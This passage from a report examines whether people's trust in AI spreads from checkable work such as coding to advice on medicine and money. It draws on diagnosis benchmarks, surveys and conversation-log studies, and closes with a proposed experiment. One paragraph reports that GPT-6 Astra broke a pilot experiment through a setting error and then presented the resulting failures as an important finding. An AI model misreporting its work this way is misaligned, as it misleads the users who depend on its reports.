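AI advice on medicine can thus be partly checked, and researchers can check it better than patients can. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases that already had an accepted diagnosis, compared with 36% for general physicians who worked alone with reference materials. Sizov notes that such cases usually go to specialists or teams, but the comparison included neither. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores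 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

According to Sizov, much of the system's improvement came from stronger underlying models. If the same progress makes models better at both code and diagnosis, a model's good coding record is evidence that its medical advice is reliable too. The programmer in the example was right to raise their estimate of the medical advice's reliability, but still trusted the advice too little.

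Open-ended work has no answer key, so somebody has to grade it by hand. Epoch AI hand-grades AI output on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, against the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of that standard on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

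One of the errors shows why such work is hard for a user to check. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An analysis of the Brazilian market could contain a similar mistake and still read well, and the programmer would need to know the subject to notice it.

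Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by November none of the six models tested had met the employee standard. The six included the two top models on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even the best benchmark scores do not guarantee acceptable work on such tasks.

### Trust and use by domain

Surveys show which kinds of advice people seek from AI and how much they say they trust it. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February what they used chatbots for. Angus Reid Forum USA's *Americans Skip the Bot Doc* (2026) reports 1,043 Americans' views on AI in healthcare. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* describes a Gallup survey about money, the closest of these topics to business strategy. All figures in the table are for the United States.

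| Source | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Chatbot use for searching for information | About 40% |
| Pew Research Center | Chatbot use for tasks at work, among employed adults | 38% |
| Pew Research Center | Chatbot use for medical advice | 25% or less |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | Chatbot use for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| Angus Reid Forum USA | Use of AI for health and wellness | 14% |
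| Angus Reid Forum USA | Trust in AI in healthcare | 44% |
| Kemp | Use of AI for financial guidance, among people who sought guidance | 18% |
| Kemp | At least some confidence in AI's financial expertise | 30% or less |

The lower figures for medicine and money fit the idea that people treat these subjects as different from everyday AI tasks. But they also reflect how often people need each kind of help, and the health figures vary widely with the wording of the question. Use and trust also differ. More Americans trust AI in healthcare than use it there, and only 3% have a great deal of confidence in its financial expertise.

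Trust in AI for healthcare fell from 52% in 2024 to 44% in 2026, while AI became much better at code and mathematics. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI in general also became less positive in 2026, after improving for two years. These declines are evidence against a strong spread of trust from code and mathematics to other uses of AI across the whole population. They are only weak evidence about programmers, because most people never see an AI's code pass a test. Worries about jobs or news of AI failures could also have outweighed any gain in trust.

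Among the 14% who used AI for health, 88% trusted it. If the overall figure of 44% covers everyone in the study, about 37% of those who did not use it trusted it. Good experiences could have produced that gap, but people who already trusted AI could also have been more willing to try it.

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) comes closer to measuring dependence. More than a quarter of adults said they had used AI for medical information in the past week, and about as many said they had acted on an AI answer without checking it. The two groups may not be the same people, and the second includes anyone who acted on an unchecked answer about any topic, whether a recipe or a drug.

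### Records that follow the same people

If trust spreads from code to advice, people who start by asking for code should later ask about more personal or consequential matters. Conversation records can show whether they do, but they can't show why.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, analysed 825,000 exchanges dating from December 2022 to January 2026, taken from chat histories donated by 300 people. They measured the variety of each person's topics with Shannon diversity, an index that rises when someone uses more topics or divides their conversations more evenly between them. The index rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If it uses natural logarithms, that is like going from 2.7 equally common topics to 5.5.

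Karnam and colleagues also compared ChatGPT conversations that used GPT-3.5 with those that used the newer GPT-4o. The share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o and the share about mathematics was 36% lower, while the share about health was 33% higher. Upward spread of trust would produce this order, with checkable tasks first and advice later.

There are several other explanations. GPT-4o was a better model and added voice conversations, which may have suited personal questions. Programmers may have moved their coding to specialised tools, which would lower coding's share of their ChatGPT conversations without any change in trust. People who talk to a chatbot more often also tend to cover more topics. Karnam and colleagues suggest that wider use can be a sign of growing trust, but they leave open whether people trust advice about health or money as much as advice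 about cooking.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a larger study, found the opposite trend. It followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Over time, each person used it for about 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject. Users as a group changed considerably, but mainly because new users had different habits from earlier ones. People who became heavy users had behaved differently from the beginning.

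The two studies may disagree because they followed different people at different times. Karnam's participants had to have at least 100 conversations and had used ChatGPT for almost two years on average. Hicke and Tomlinson's records covered six months and ended before most of the broadening Karnam and colleagues observed. Hicke and Tomlinson's averages could also hide a minority who moved from code to advice while others narrowed their use.

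*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared participants' messages with their own earlier ones, which is a better way to find change within individuals. From September 2024 to August 2026, the odds that a message used the AI as an evaluator rose 1.81-fold a year in questions about work and learning, and 2.00-fold a year in questions about relationships. People evidently became more willing to ask for the AI's judgement in both areas. But the two increases happened at the same time, so they don't show that success with work questions led people to ask about relationships.

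### Why a link between coding and trust would not prove spread

If a survey found that people who use AI for code trust its medical advice more than other people do, general enthusiasm for AI could explain the result without trust having spread from coding to medicine. In Kikuchi's survey, 60% of people more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those more concerned than excited.

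In an invented example, two equally large groups have those rates of health use, and 40% of the excited group and 10% of the concerned group use AI for code. Within each group, coders and non-coders are equally likely to use AI for health. But 80% of coders belong to the excited group, so 52% of coders use AI for health, compared with 37% of everyone else. An analyst who ignored enthusiasm would find a gap of 15 percentage points and might mistake it for spread.

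Other characteristics could have the same effect. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which compares conversations from four countries, found that younger users in India and Pakistan did more programming and women in Nigeria asked more questions about health and self-care. In the United States, adults under 50, college graduates and people with high incomes are more likely to use chatbots for health. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that, on balance, people earning at least $100,000 trusted AI companies and those earning less than $50,000 distrusted them.

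The influence could also run the other way, if a useful answer about a rash persuades someone to try the assistant for code. Following the same people over time helps control for fixed traits, such as sex or long-standing enthusiasm, but it can't remove the effect of a new model that improves at coding and medicine at the same time.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning programmers to three groups. One group would use an AI assistant whose programs pass 95% of their tests, another would use one whose programs pass 60%, and the third would do the same tasks without AI. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference between the first two came from success raising trust or from failure lowering it.

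Everyone would then answer the same questions about medicine, policy and strategy. They would give their own answer, read the assistant's advice and give a final answer, and they would be paid for accuracy. The researchers would write all the advice beforehand, so that its quality and wording did not depend on the coding. Half of the advice would be sound and half flawed, according to medical references or a panel of specialists. Participants would get no feedback until the end, when the researchers would correct any false medical information.

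Half of the participants in each group would get advice from the assistant they had seen coding or, in the group without AI, from an assistant described as one that also writes code. The rest would get advice from an assistant with a different name, described as made by a different company with different software. This description matters because Longoni's participants generalised less from a failure when they learned that another state used a different contractor.

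The main measure would be how often participants changed their answers to follow the advice. If the 95% group followed it more than the group without AI, the effect of the coding success would have spread to the advice. If the 60% group followed it less than the group without AI, the coding errors would have caused contagion. Separate results for sound and flawed advice would show whether a good coding record made people more likely to follow flawed advice, and whether a bad one made them reject sound advice. Participants would also rate the assistant at coding and at each kind of advice, before and after the coding, to show whether a change in behaviour came with a change in trust.

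The experiment would have to be large. In Biswas's study, about three tenths of a difference in belief carried over to the next task, so a 35-point gap in coding might produce a gap of about 10 points in what people expect of the advice. By the study's estimates, that gap would change how often people let the AI answer by only about five percentage points. If following advice works similarly, and the rate at which people follow it has a standard deviation of 25 points across individuals, the researchers would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

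Testing whether a separate assistant halves the spread would take about 3,100 people per group, nearly eight times as many. A cheaper first study could use one assistant throughout and tell half of the participants the correct medical answers as they went along. If trust carried over from coding lasts only where feedback is missing, the assistant's coding record should soon stop affecting how often those participants follow its medical advice. It should still affect the other participants when the researchers test them again a month later.
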